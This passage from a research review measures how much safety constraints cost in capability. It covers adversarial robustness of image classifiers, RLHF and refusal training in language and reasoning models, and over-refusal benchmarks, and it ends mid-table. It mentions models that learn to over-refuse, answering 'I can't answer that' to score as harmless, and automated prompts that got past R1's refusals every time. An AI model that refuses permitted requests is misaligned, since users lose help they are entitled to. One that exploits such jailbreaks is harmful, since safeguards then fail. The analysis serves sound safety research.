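d · p / (1 − p)

With p at 0.95, a classifier that gets 99 percent of clean inputs right can get at most 19 percent right under attack.

The limit disappears as p approaches 1, so it may not apply to real photographs if they contain features that are both reliable and hard to alter. They probably do, because people recognise objects almost without error and small changes rarely fool them. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that images of different classes in common datasets lie further apart than the usual attacks can move them. A classifier that is both accurate and robust therefore exists for those images, and Yang and colleagues blamed training methods for the failure to find it. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had argued in 2018 that robust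 learning can need much more data than ordinary learning.

The leaderboard supports the second camp on much of the cost. The 2018 entry classified 87.14 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 44.04 percent under attack. Both figures have since risen substantially, mainly because of better methods and more data. At any given time, however, developers still have to trade one kind of accuracy against the other. A 2024 system that blends a robust network with an ordinary one reaches 95.23 percent accuracy on clean images, 1.5 points more than the most robust network, but its accuracy under attack is 5.7 points lower.

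### The gap in points

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not an ordinary classifier's accuracy on the same test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The table gives the average gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points, against three baselines: the best ordinary classifier of all time, the best up to the robust model's year of publication, and an ordinary network of the same or similar design.

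| Test and attack limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ever | Gap to best by that year | Gap to same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.49 | 12.01 | 11.92 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in total | 20 | 91.79 | 7.71 | 7.70 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.61 | 29.47 | 29.40 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.12 | 17.88 | 17.76 | 8.52 |

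CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The limit in the second row applies to the combined size of all changes to an image. It allows only a weaker attack, which helps explain the smaller gaps.

Comparing networks of the same design comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, and it shrinks the gap by a third to a half. For about half the models, Bunzel had to use a related design because nobody had published an ordinary score for the exact one. Using only exact matches affects the CIFAR-100 gap the most, reducing it from 17.5 points to 14.0.

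These averages also include models that nobody would deploy today. One CIFAR-10 entry from 2020, a small network whose resistance to attack is partly provable, has a clean accuracy of 44.73 percent. The ten most robust models on each test do better. On average, they trail the best ordinary classifier by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. The gap still depends heavily on the baseline. On ImageNet, the ten trail the median ordinary classifier by only 4.6 points.

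Matching models by year changes the gap by at most 0.12 points on any test. The standard benchmarks had already saturated, so nearly every robust model is compared with the same reference whichever year it came out. Matching by year is useful only while the best standard scores are still rising.

### From points to years

Converting the gap into years requires choosing a robust model, and the model at the top of the leaderboard may not be the most robust. Under the standard attack, the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 75.28 percent, from a 2024 model called MeanSparse with 93.60 percent clean accuracy. A stronger attack reduces its robust accuracy to 73.10 percent. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues, at 73.71 percent, is therefore the most robust on the best evidence available. Measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it.

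For each leading model, the table gives the date when the best ordinary classifiers reached the same accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-100 dates come from records Eckersley and Nasser collected in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, and the others come from the earlier table.

| Model | Year | Score used | Accuracy | Frontier year | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 leader | 2024 | Clean | 93.68 | 2014 | 10 |
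| CIFAR-10 leader | 2024 | Under attack | 73.71 | 2010 or earlier | At least 14 |
| CIFAR-100 leader | 2023 | Clean | 75.22 | 2014 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 leader | 2023 | Under attack | 42.66 | 2012 or earlier | At least 11 |
| ImageNet leader | 2024 | Clean | 78.80 | 2015 | 9 |
| ImageNet leader | 2024 | Under attack | 62.12 | 2013 | 11 |

Using MeanSparse for CIFAR-10 would give the same lags. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.94 percent accuracy on clean images, which also matches the 2015 level, a nine-year lag for a model from 2024.

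The three lags in clean accuracy are nearly equal, although the gaps range from 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 to 21 on CIFAR-100. A point represents much more progress on an easy test than on a hard one, and converting the scores to dates corrects for that. The similarity is partly luck, however, because a single system set the matching record on both CIFAR tests on the same day in September 2014.

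The lags for accuracy under attack compare a robust model's accuracy under attack with an older, ordinary model's accuracy on unaltered images. Strictly, they are not capability lags, because the ordinary network on the leaderboard gets nothing right under the same attack, and no unconstrained model in these comparisons has reached 73.71 percent under attack. A company that expects constant attacks might still find them useful, since its customers would get roughly the reliability that ordinary users had in 2010. For a company that expects few attacks, the lag in clean accuracy is closer to what its customers would notice.

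An incomplete list of past records can distort either kind of lag. Bunzel's year-by-year table gives 93.57 percent as the best ordinary CIFAR-10 score up to 2018. Eckersley and Nasser's list attributes that score to ResNet in December 2015, when several systems had already beaten it. Using Bunzel's table would match the leading robust model to 2019 and give a lag of five years instead of ten. The missing records hardly affect the gaps in percentage points, because few robust models are that old.

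### How much of the lag comes from robustness

Adversarial training accounts for only about three months of the ten-year lag. The frontier first passed the robust leader's 93.68 percent on CIFAR-10 in September 2014. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 96.0 percent, a level the frontier first passed in December 2014, so a developer who released one in 2024 would also have been almost ten years behind.

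The three-month figure understates the loss. The robust network misclassifies 6.3 percent of clean images, compared with 4.0 percent for the ordinary one, so it makes over 50 percent more errors. The difference in time is small only because the record happened to jump by nearly three points that autumn. The ordinary network also trained without the synthetic images used for the robust one, and might have done better with them.

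ImageNet gives a more believable split because its record rose more steadily over the relevant years. The ordinary counterparts of the robust ImageNet models have a median accuracy of 83.12 percent, which matches the 2018 record. About six years of the nine-year lag therefore come from using designs and training recipes that were behind the frontier, and about three come from adversarial training. On both tests, most of the lag would remain if the developer dropped the constraint and changed nothing else.

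### Whether the lag is growing

The next table follows the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard at successive dates.

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Frontier year for clean accuracy | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training in its present form | 87.14 | 44.04 | 2012 | 6 |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69 | 59.53 | 2012 | 7 |
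| 2020 | Larger network | 91.10 | 65.87 | 2013 | 7 |
| 2021 | Better use of altered training images | 92.23 | 66.56 | 2014 | 7 |
| 2023 | Synthetic images and a redesigned network | 93.27 | 71.07 | 2014 | 9 |
| 2024 | More synthetic images | 93.68 | 73.71 | 2014 | 10 |

Robust models took six years to make a gain in clean accuracy that frontier models had made in two. By the earlier formula, the lag should have grown by two-thirds of a year each year, or four years in total, and it did. The pattern is similar on ImageNet, where the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.56 percent in 2019 to 77.35 percent in 2024, and the lag grew from six years to nine.

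These classifiers did not all meet a fixed standard, as the private models in the earlier comparison did. Their robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points over the period, so much of the developers' progress went into stronger protection instead of catching up with ordinary classifiers on clean images. A developer who accepted 2018's level of protection could get higher accuracy on clean images today. The blended system reaches 95.23 percent, for example, although that score also matches ordinary classifiers from 2014.

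A constraint can also have a short lag and not work. One defence from 2020 had a clean accuracy of 93.79 percent, higher than any model in the table. Its lag was six years, a year shorter than that of the most robust model of 2020, but its accuracy fell to 0.26 percent under the standard attack.

### What more computation buys

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the size, the number of attack steps, the training loss and whether the network also saw a million synthetic images. They sorted the runs by computation, took the best robust accuracy at each level and fitted

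accuracy = C × (operations)^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which would raise a model from 70 percent to about 71.6. Going from 70 to 80 percent would take roughly 600,000 times the computation.

The fit is loose. Computation explains about three-quarters of the variation, and the runs span only two orders of magnitude. The researchers' best network reached 60.14 percent when the record was 71 percent. They also repeated a published recipe that had scored 63.58 percent, but got 59.92 percent and could not find the reason.

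The exponent also describes only the effect of computation, so it is a poor guide to progress in the field. Under this law, going from 44.04 percent in 2018 to 73.71 percent in 2024 would take over 10^22 times as much computation. The 2024 training run used only a little over 10^21 operations in total, so the 2018 run would have had to use less than one operation. Most of the improvement must have come from better data and methods.

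Bartoldson and colleagues modelled data as well as computation. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. Their formula for the error of a network with N parameters and D training images, when the synthetic images are as good as real ones, is

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not, so it limits how robust the network can become.

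The formula showed that earlier teams had trained networks that were too large on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 70.69 to 71.59 percent using the same computation as a previous record-holder and a network less than a third of the size. That gain would otherwise have taken about 3.5 times the computation, according to the law of Debenedetti and colleagues. With more computation, they then reached 73.71 percent.

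Even with unlimited perfect training images, these classifiers would need an estimated 10^30 operations to match people, which would take 25,000 of the best chips of 2024 around 3,000 years. If the 2024 computing budget grew fourfold every year, it would reach 10^30 operations in about fifteen years.

Extending the 0.01 exponent from the 2024 record to human level also gives about 10^30. The match is weak evidence because an exponent that rounds to 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, which would give answers from 10^39 down to 10^27, respectively. Both studies still imply that closing the gap through computation alone would take an infeasible amount of it.

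### A ceiling near 90 percent

In Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, robust accuracy levels off at about 90 percent, however large the network. To find out why, they examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network got wrong under attack. GPT-4 and three members of the research team classified the altered versions of these images.

They judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning the picture no longer fitted its original label. In about two-fifths of these, the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else, and the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The rest showed nothing recognisable. If people also correctly labelled every image the network got right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46 percent, very close to the predicted ceiling.

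Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 percent and the estimate for people to 96.46. It also moves the matching date for accuracy under attack to 2011 and shortens that lag from at least fourteen years to thirteen. The correction is biased in the network's favour, though, because the team only looked for invalid images among its mistakes, and some of the images it classified "correctly" may also have been invalid.

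The human study is small, and its subjects knew what the research was about. The attack was also aimed at the network, so 90 percent does not measure how people would fare against changes designed to fool them. But if that ceiling is roughly right, the measured lag would grow every year even for a network that withstood attacks as well as people do. Such a network would score about 90 percent on this test. The best ordinary classifier passed 90 percent on clean images in 2012, so the network would be rated fourteen years behind in 2026 and fifteen in 2027.

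### Results from 2025 and 2026

RobustBench has no CIFAR-10 entry newer than 2024. This fits the prediction of slow progress but doesn't prove it, since many researchers have moved from image classifiers to language models.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the success rate of attacks on image models falls by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters. Its tests consist of random noise, masks, pasted objects and standard sets of corrupted or stylised pictures. The RobustBench attack searches for the change that would hurt a particular model most, and none of these tests do that. Larger models can cope much better with ordinary disturbances and still be easy to fool on purpose.

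*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric reason for the difficulty. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, but photographs of any one class vary in only about 20 independent ways. The paper finds that the images an ordinary network assigns to a class with over 90 percent confidence vary in about 3,060 ways. The images that the network classifies as cats therefore fill nearly all the available space, and any picture of a dog lies close to one of them. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted a narrower range of images for each class, but even the best accepted a far wider range than that of real photographs. This is consistent with the scaling studies' finding that a large gap remains, though it does not test the 90 percent ceiling.

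In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time. This result is less damning than it looks, because exactly one classifier in each pair could match a person's choice, so the average had to be 50 percent.

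The test of 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the images, is more informative. Those models agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. High robust accuracy therefore does not mean that a network classifies images as people do, and even a score of 90 percent on the leaderboard would not show that it does.

### Robustness in language models

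Two recent results suggest that the loss of capability progress could follow a different pattern in language models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes an experiment with spam filters built from Pythia models of several sizes. It measured how much adversarial training each filter needed before one fixed, automated attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. The computation required grew roughly as model size to the power 0.6, while pretraining computation grew in direct proportion to size because every Pythia model was trained on the same amount of text.

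A model ten times larger would therefore need ten times the compute for pretraining but only about four times the compute for the defence. If the defence used 10 percent as much compute as pretraining for the smaller model, it would use about 4 percent as much for the larger one. The compute multiplier would fall from 1.10 to 1.04, and the lag from about nineteen days to eight. However, the result covers a narrow task and a single attack, and training against a weaker attack did not meet the target at any model size.

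*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that letting a model use more computation when answering can greatly improve its resistance to attacks that combine images and text, provided that training has already taught the model enough to benefit from it. This overhead is easy to state as a percentage of inference computation, as Leike proposed. The paper also cites work in which longer reasoning increased the risk when outsiders could see the reasoning or the model acted on its own.

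Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, doubt that such results will add up to measurable progress. With image classifiers, everyone agrees on what the attacker may change, by how much, and what counts as a mistake. Even so, a decade of work has not solved the problem. For language models, they argue, all three are unclear:

- Whether an answer is harmful has no formal definition. Researchers usually let another language model decide, and its judgements are less reliable than people's.
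- No natural limit applies to what an attacker may type, so nothing corresponds to the 8/255 that makes two image defences comparable.
- Automated searches miss weaknesses that human experts find. A low success rate may therefore reflect a poor search instead of a safe model.
- Companies change their models and the filters around them without notice, so a test from one month may not apply to the next.

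The last of these directly affects measuring a capability lag, because dating a constrained model requires testing a fixed version of it. The others make it hard to tell whether two constrained models meet the same standard. On CIFAR-10, a developer can choose between a ten-year lag with 73.71 percent robust accuracy and a slightly shorter lag with 68.06 percent. With a chatbot, the developer may be able to measure the lag but not the protection gained.

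Rando and colleagues also set out the opposing case. Progress may be less visible because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Preventing a few kinds of harmful answer could also be simpler than classifying every image correctly, since some instructions should never appear in any context. The last argument is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this is probably true of typical attacks, but they see little improvement against the worst attacks, which matter more as models become more capable.

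They recommend that researchers who want scientific progress work on small, well-defined problems, as the image community did, and judge studies of real-world weaknesses separately. Tests of language models also need a separate measure of usefulness, because a model that declined every request would never give a harmful answer but would be useless. An image classifier has to give some answer, so its clean accuracy already reflects its mistakes on ordinary pictures.

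## Language models trained to refuse harmful requests

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help poisoning someone. They usually do this late in training, while also teaching the model to follow instructions, so refusal training's effect on capability is hard to isolate. Instruction training raises a model's scores on many tests, while refusal training may lower them, so comparing the model before and after gives only the net effect.

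### Fine-tuning on human preferences

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The training had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and GPT-3 trained on imitating them.
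2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings.
3. The model from the first step answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the model to earn higher scores.

Contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to answers from GPT-3 85 percent of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But RLHF made the model worse on several standard tests. The table gives the largest model's scores out of 100 when the prompt included worked examples.

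| Test | Task | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | Reading that needs some arithmetic | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| WMT 2015 | French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the likeliest continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows OpenAI's remedy, which was to continue training on ordinary pretraining text during the third step. The model then maximises the average of

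r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + γ · log π(z)

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability the model gives to a text, π₀ is the probability it gave before the third step, and z is a passage of pretraining text. The β term penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, and the γ term rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well. In tests on the smallest model, raising β to 100 times its usual value did not restore the lost scores, so the β term could not replace the γ term.

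The recovery was less complete without worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the model trained with RLHF alone scored 13.1, and the model also trained on pretraining text scored only 15.2.

Fine-tuning InstructGPT used about 1.8 percent as much computation as GPT-3's original training. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, that computation alone would delay progress by less than four days. None of these figures measures how much refusing harmful requests slows progress, because OpenAI put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, and InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when the result could cause harm.

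### The effect of model size

Research at Anthropic suggested that large models avoid most of the capability loss. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They put a prompt of about 4,600 words before each question instead of retraining the models. The prompt contained fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, none of which showed a refusal. On two tests of writing Python code, it lowered the smaller models' scores and raised those of the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered the scores of models of every size.

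The following year Anthropic applied RLHF to such models to make them both helpful and harmless. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) averaged the results of seven tests of language and knowledge. Without worked examples, small models lost accuracy, while the 13-billion-parameter and 52-billion-parameter models gained. With worked examples, the two large models stayed level. TriviaQA was the only test on which they did not improve. The next smaller model had 2.7 billion parameters, so the change from loss to gain comes somewhere between 2.7 and 13 billion.

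Bai and colleagues think large models do better partly because they forget less when they learn something new. But the experiment also favoured large models. The contractors' feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training text resembled what those models already wrote, and the format of the multiple-choice questions tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

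InstructGPT shows no such benefit from size. The next table gives the change from GPT-3 in points, again with worked examples in the prompt.

| Test and method | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, RLHF alone | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0, with pretraining text | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Translation, RLHF alone | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.4 |
| Translation, with pretraining text | −3.7 | −1.9 | −3.2 |

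With RLHF alone, the largest InstructGPT model's test scores fell the most. The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement with Anthropic's results. SQuAD and translation tests compare a model's wording with a reference answer, so a model that has learned to give fuller answers can lose points even when it is correct. Most of Anthropic's tests are multiple choice and don't have this problem. Mixing pretraining text into the training affected InstructGPT's scores far more than model size did.

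### Forgetting and model averaging

Training a model on conversations can damage unrelated skills such as translation, because both depend on the same weights. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked this forgetting during training. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round, the model generated several answers to every prompt, and they trained it on the answers that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores fell steadily. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell, so a study that stopped early could have reported a gain on those tests.

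Lin and colleagues then compared ways to limit the damage, such as stopping early, penalising large changes to the weights, or training only a small set of added weights. All of them reduced forgetting, but they also lowered the reward. The best compromise was to average the weights from before and after RLHF:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

where θ₀ are the weights before, θ₁ the weights after, and α a number between 0 and 1. This takes no further training. A refined version uses a different α for the early, middle and late layers of the network. On Zephyr-7B-β, an open chatbot, it raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The share of answers that GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred to GPT-4's own also rose, from 8.1 to 9.3 percent. Lin and colleagues say their method reduces the tax but does not eliminate it.

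They also tried replaying pretraining text, an approach similar to OpenAI's. Replay did worse than averaging on two of three groups of tests, even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. The replayed text was only about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

### The case for a negative tax

Bai and colleagues concluded that RLHF causes essentially no loss of performance in large models and often improves it. When they applied it to models already specialised in Python, the larger ones got better at programming, although the human feedback contained hardly any code. If safety training makes a product better, its performance tax is negative in Leike's sense, and a developer has little reason to skip it.

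The weakness of this argument is that it uses the raw model as the baseline. Raw language models continue a text and often fail to answer the question, so almost any training in following instructions will improve their scores. Bai and colleagues themselves think this is probably why their programming models improved. To use invented numbers, if learning to follow instructions adds five points and learning to refuse takes away two, the finished model scores three points more than the raw one, which looks like a negative tax. But a competitor who trained only for helpfulness would gain all five points, and a lag should be measured against that unconstrained model.

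Bai and colleagues found a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained only on harmlessness did worse than chance at picking the more helpful of two answers, and one trained only on helpfulness did equally badly at picking the more harmless one. The conflict was milder in large models. Giving harmlessness ten times the weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in a reward model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion. This supports the optimists, but models that score answers may behave differently from models that generate them.

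A cleaner test is to add refusal training to a model that already follows instructions. Several recent studies have done this with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

### Refusal training in reasoning models

DeepSeek first trained its R1 model to reason, then to be helpful and harmless. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simplified this to two stages, reasoning training followed by refusal training. For the first stage, they downloaded three finished reasoning models, s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, which all have 32 billion parameters and build on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. For the second, they trained each model for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, which took 10 to 15 minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips.

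They used two sets of refusals. In *DirectRefusal*, which they made, the chain of thought is a single fixed sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In *SafeChain*, the chain of thought discusses the request at length before the refusal.

The researchers measured harmfulness by asking each model 1,000 new harmful questions and having another model judge the answers. They measured reasoning with AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems). The table gives percentages for s1.1-32B.

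| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Reasoning training made harmful answers more than three times as common. DirectRefusal almost eliminated them, but it erased the whole gain in reasoning and left the model weaker than Qwen2.5 on all three tests. SafeChain lowered scores by only seven points on average, but the model still gave almost twice as many harmful answers as Qwen2.5.

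The other two models were tested only on GPQA, where training on DirectRefusal lowered each one's score by about 15 points. SafeChain's effects varied. The DeepSeek model lost one point, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. LIMO lost eight points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

The direction of these results is better established than their size. The version of GPQA used here has 198 questions, so a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A second team, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), later repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on s1.1-32B in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They also got 35.4 percent on GPQA, but they got 74.4 percent on MATH-500, where the first study had found 48.8. The two teams' results differed even before refusal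 training, when the model solved 12 of the 30 AIME problems in the first study and 8 in the second.

### Why short refusals cost more

DirectRefusal trains the model on the same one-sentence chain of thought 5,000 times. A model that learns to reason so briefly will do badly at mathematics, which requires long chains of thought. SafeChain preserves the model's habit of reasoning at length, even though that reasoning leads to a refusal.

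Xie and colleagues argue for a more general explanation, that the damage comes from training on text unlike what the model would write itself. To test this, they compared the solutions that a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 gave to mathematics problems before and after refusal training. The more DirectRefusal examples they used, the less the solutions resembled the original ones, and accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 percent. This result alone is weak evidence, because any heavy training will change a model's style and accuracy together. In a more convincing second experiment, they kept the number of examples at 600 and had the model rewrite some of them in its own words. As the rewritten share rose from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 percent.

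The explanation also fits the DeepSeek model's small loss after training on SafeChain, whose text came from a closely related DeepSeek model. But the trained model also became only slightly safer, so the training may have changed it less. The rewriting results also do not separate the effect of familiarity from that of length, since a model asked to restate a one-sentence thought in its own words will probably write more than one sentence.

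### Two remedies

In the first remedy, which Xie and colleagues call *distribution-grounded refinement*, the model rephrases each chain of thought and each refusal before its refusal training. A filter discards rewrites that are too long or that comment on the task instead of doing it, and restores the originals. Training then proceeds as usual. The table gives average percentages over four reasoning tests and three safety tests.

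| Model | Refusal training | Reasoning | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | None | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| s1.1-32B | None | 68.4 | 27.6 |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 47.0 | 97.0 |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal, rewritten | 60.1 | 93.9 |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss, leaving a loss of about nine points for the smaller model and eight for the larger. It helped much less with STAR-1, another set of refusals with carefully filtered reasoning. The smaller model's average rose only from 40.7 to 44.1 percent, still almost 14 points short.

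These averages also depend on a 5,000-token limit on thinking and answering. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, s1.1-7B scored 28.7 percent before any refusal training, half the score of the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of that size. It probably reached the limit on many questions, so some of the later changes in its score may reflect the length of its answers more than their quality.

The loss disappeared in one run. Xie and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the rewritten examples using QLoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The model scored 59.2 percent on reasoning, and 98.7 percent of its answers were safe. However, the control run, which used the original examples, is suspicious because its scores on all three safety tests were identical to those of the model without refusal training. Either the training had no effect or the table repeats the baseline.

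The second remedy changes the training procedure. In *SAVeR2* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model learns from rewards for four things: checking in its reasoning whether a request is harmful, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two agree, and offering useful alternatives when it refuses. It practises mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems at the same time. At each step, the computer calculates one gradient for safety, g_s, and one for reasoning, g_r. If they conflict, it removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes the reasoning gradient:

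g̃_s = g_s − (min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

For example, if g_s is (3, −2) and g_r is (0, 1), the corrected safety gradient is (3, 0). The correction removes only the part of the step that would harm reasoning. Sun and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, this prevents any loss of reasoning. The proof applies to small steps and to the kinds of problem in the training data, so other abilities could still suffer.

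The method was tested on three smaller versions of R1. The reasoning scores are averages over five tests, and the safety scores come from WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to trick a model into answering harmful requests.

| Parameters | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Safe answers before | Safe answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | 56.0 | 98.0 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 53.2 | 98.4 |
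| 14 billion | 73.3 | 73.8 | 56.0 | 100.0 |

The average loss is close to zero. The full R1, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6 to 85.3 percent on a knowledge test. But the loss in one skill can be larger than the average. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8 to 33.7 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

The comparison also favors the method, because the safe model had extra practice in reasoning that the original did not. A competitor could give a model the same practice without the safety training, and that model might score higher than either. The case for a negative tax has the same baseline problem.

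### One loss converted into months

The GPQA scores for s1.1-32B allow a rough conversion. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, and s1.1-32B followed in early February 2025, a little under five months later. In that time, reasoning training raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter open model from 40.4 to 58.6 percent. SafeChain then took away 7.1 of the 18.2 points gained. If progress had been even, that would be

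7.1 / 18.2 × 4.7 months ≈ 1.8 months

The same calculation gives a lag of two months on AIME and about three weeks on MATH-500. DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's scores below Qwen2.5's on every test, so its lag is more than 4.7 months. Rewritten refusals lowered the model's GPQA score from 60.1 percent to 47.0 percent, both measured in the same study, for a lag of about three months.

Progress was uneven, however. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, released on 20 January 2025, scored 55.6 percent and was the first of these models to pass the 51.5 percent that s1.1-32B scored after SafeChain. Matching dates directly gives a lag of about three weeks instead of 1.8 months.

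Sampling error adds more uncertainty. With 198 questions, the 95 percent interval around 51.5 percent runs from about 45 to 58, which corresponds to a lag of anywhere from almost zero to three and a half months. The period was also unusual, because open models had just learned to reason. GPQA scores were rising by 46 points a year, and at half that rate the same loss would equal twice as many months of progress. At best, this evidence supports an estimated lag of a few weeks to a few months for SafeChain, relative to open models of the same size rather than the frontier.

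### What a frontier developer pays

These experiments spend only a few minutes training a finished model to refuse, without mixing in other text to help preserve its earlier skills. A large developer is unlikely to work this way. InstructGPT shows that mixing in such text can make a large difference, and *SAVeR2* comes close to removing the average loss by training safety and reasoning together. A developer can also find a loss in testing and correct it before release, for instance by training longer on reasoning.

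Huang and colleagues trained their models to imitate written examples, while DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that their results may not carry over. Their models are also small by current standards. If the size effect Anthropic found holds for refusals in reasoning models, frontier models would lose less.

DeepSeek's safety stage, however, may have had little effect on R1's capabilities because it did little to make the model safer. Huang and colleagues cite a security test in which automatically generated prompts got past R1's refusals every time. A developer that wants refusals to withstand determined attackers may need much heavier training. It may also filter requests or outputs, or remove dangerous material from the training data, and these measures have drawbacks of their own. The most direct measurement would compare a released frontier model with a version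 given the same helpfulness training but no refusal training.

### Over-refusal

Mathematics tests contain few questions that look dangerous, so they can't detect *over-refusal*, which is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Bai and colleagues saw this result from the way they collected training data. Their contractors tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the worse of each pair, so the data taught models what to avoid but not how to reply well. A model could score high for harmlessness just by saying "I can't answer that", which was easier to learn than being helpful.

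XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures over-refusal with 450 short handwritten prompts. Of these, 250 are safe but contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. The other 200 are unsafe, so a model can't do well by answering everything. OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues introduced in 2024, has about 80,000 prompts. A language model produced them by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones that still look suspicious, and other models checked the results. OR-Bench also has a subset of about 1,000 hard prompts and a separate set of harmful prompts.

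The table gives Sun and colleagues' results for research models with about 7 billion parameters. It shows the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused on XSTest and two similar tests, and the average percentage of safe answers on two sets of harmful requests.

| Refusal training | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Safe answers |
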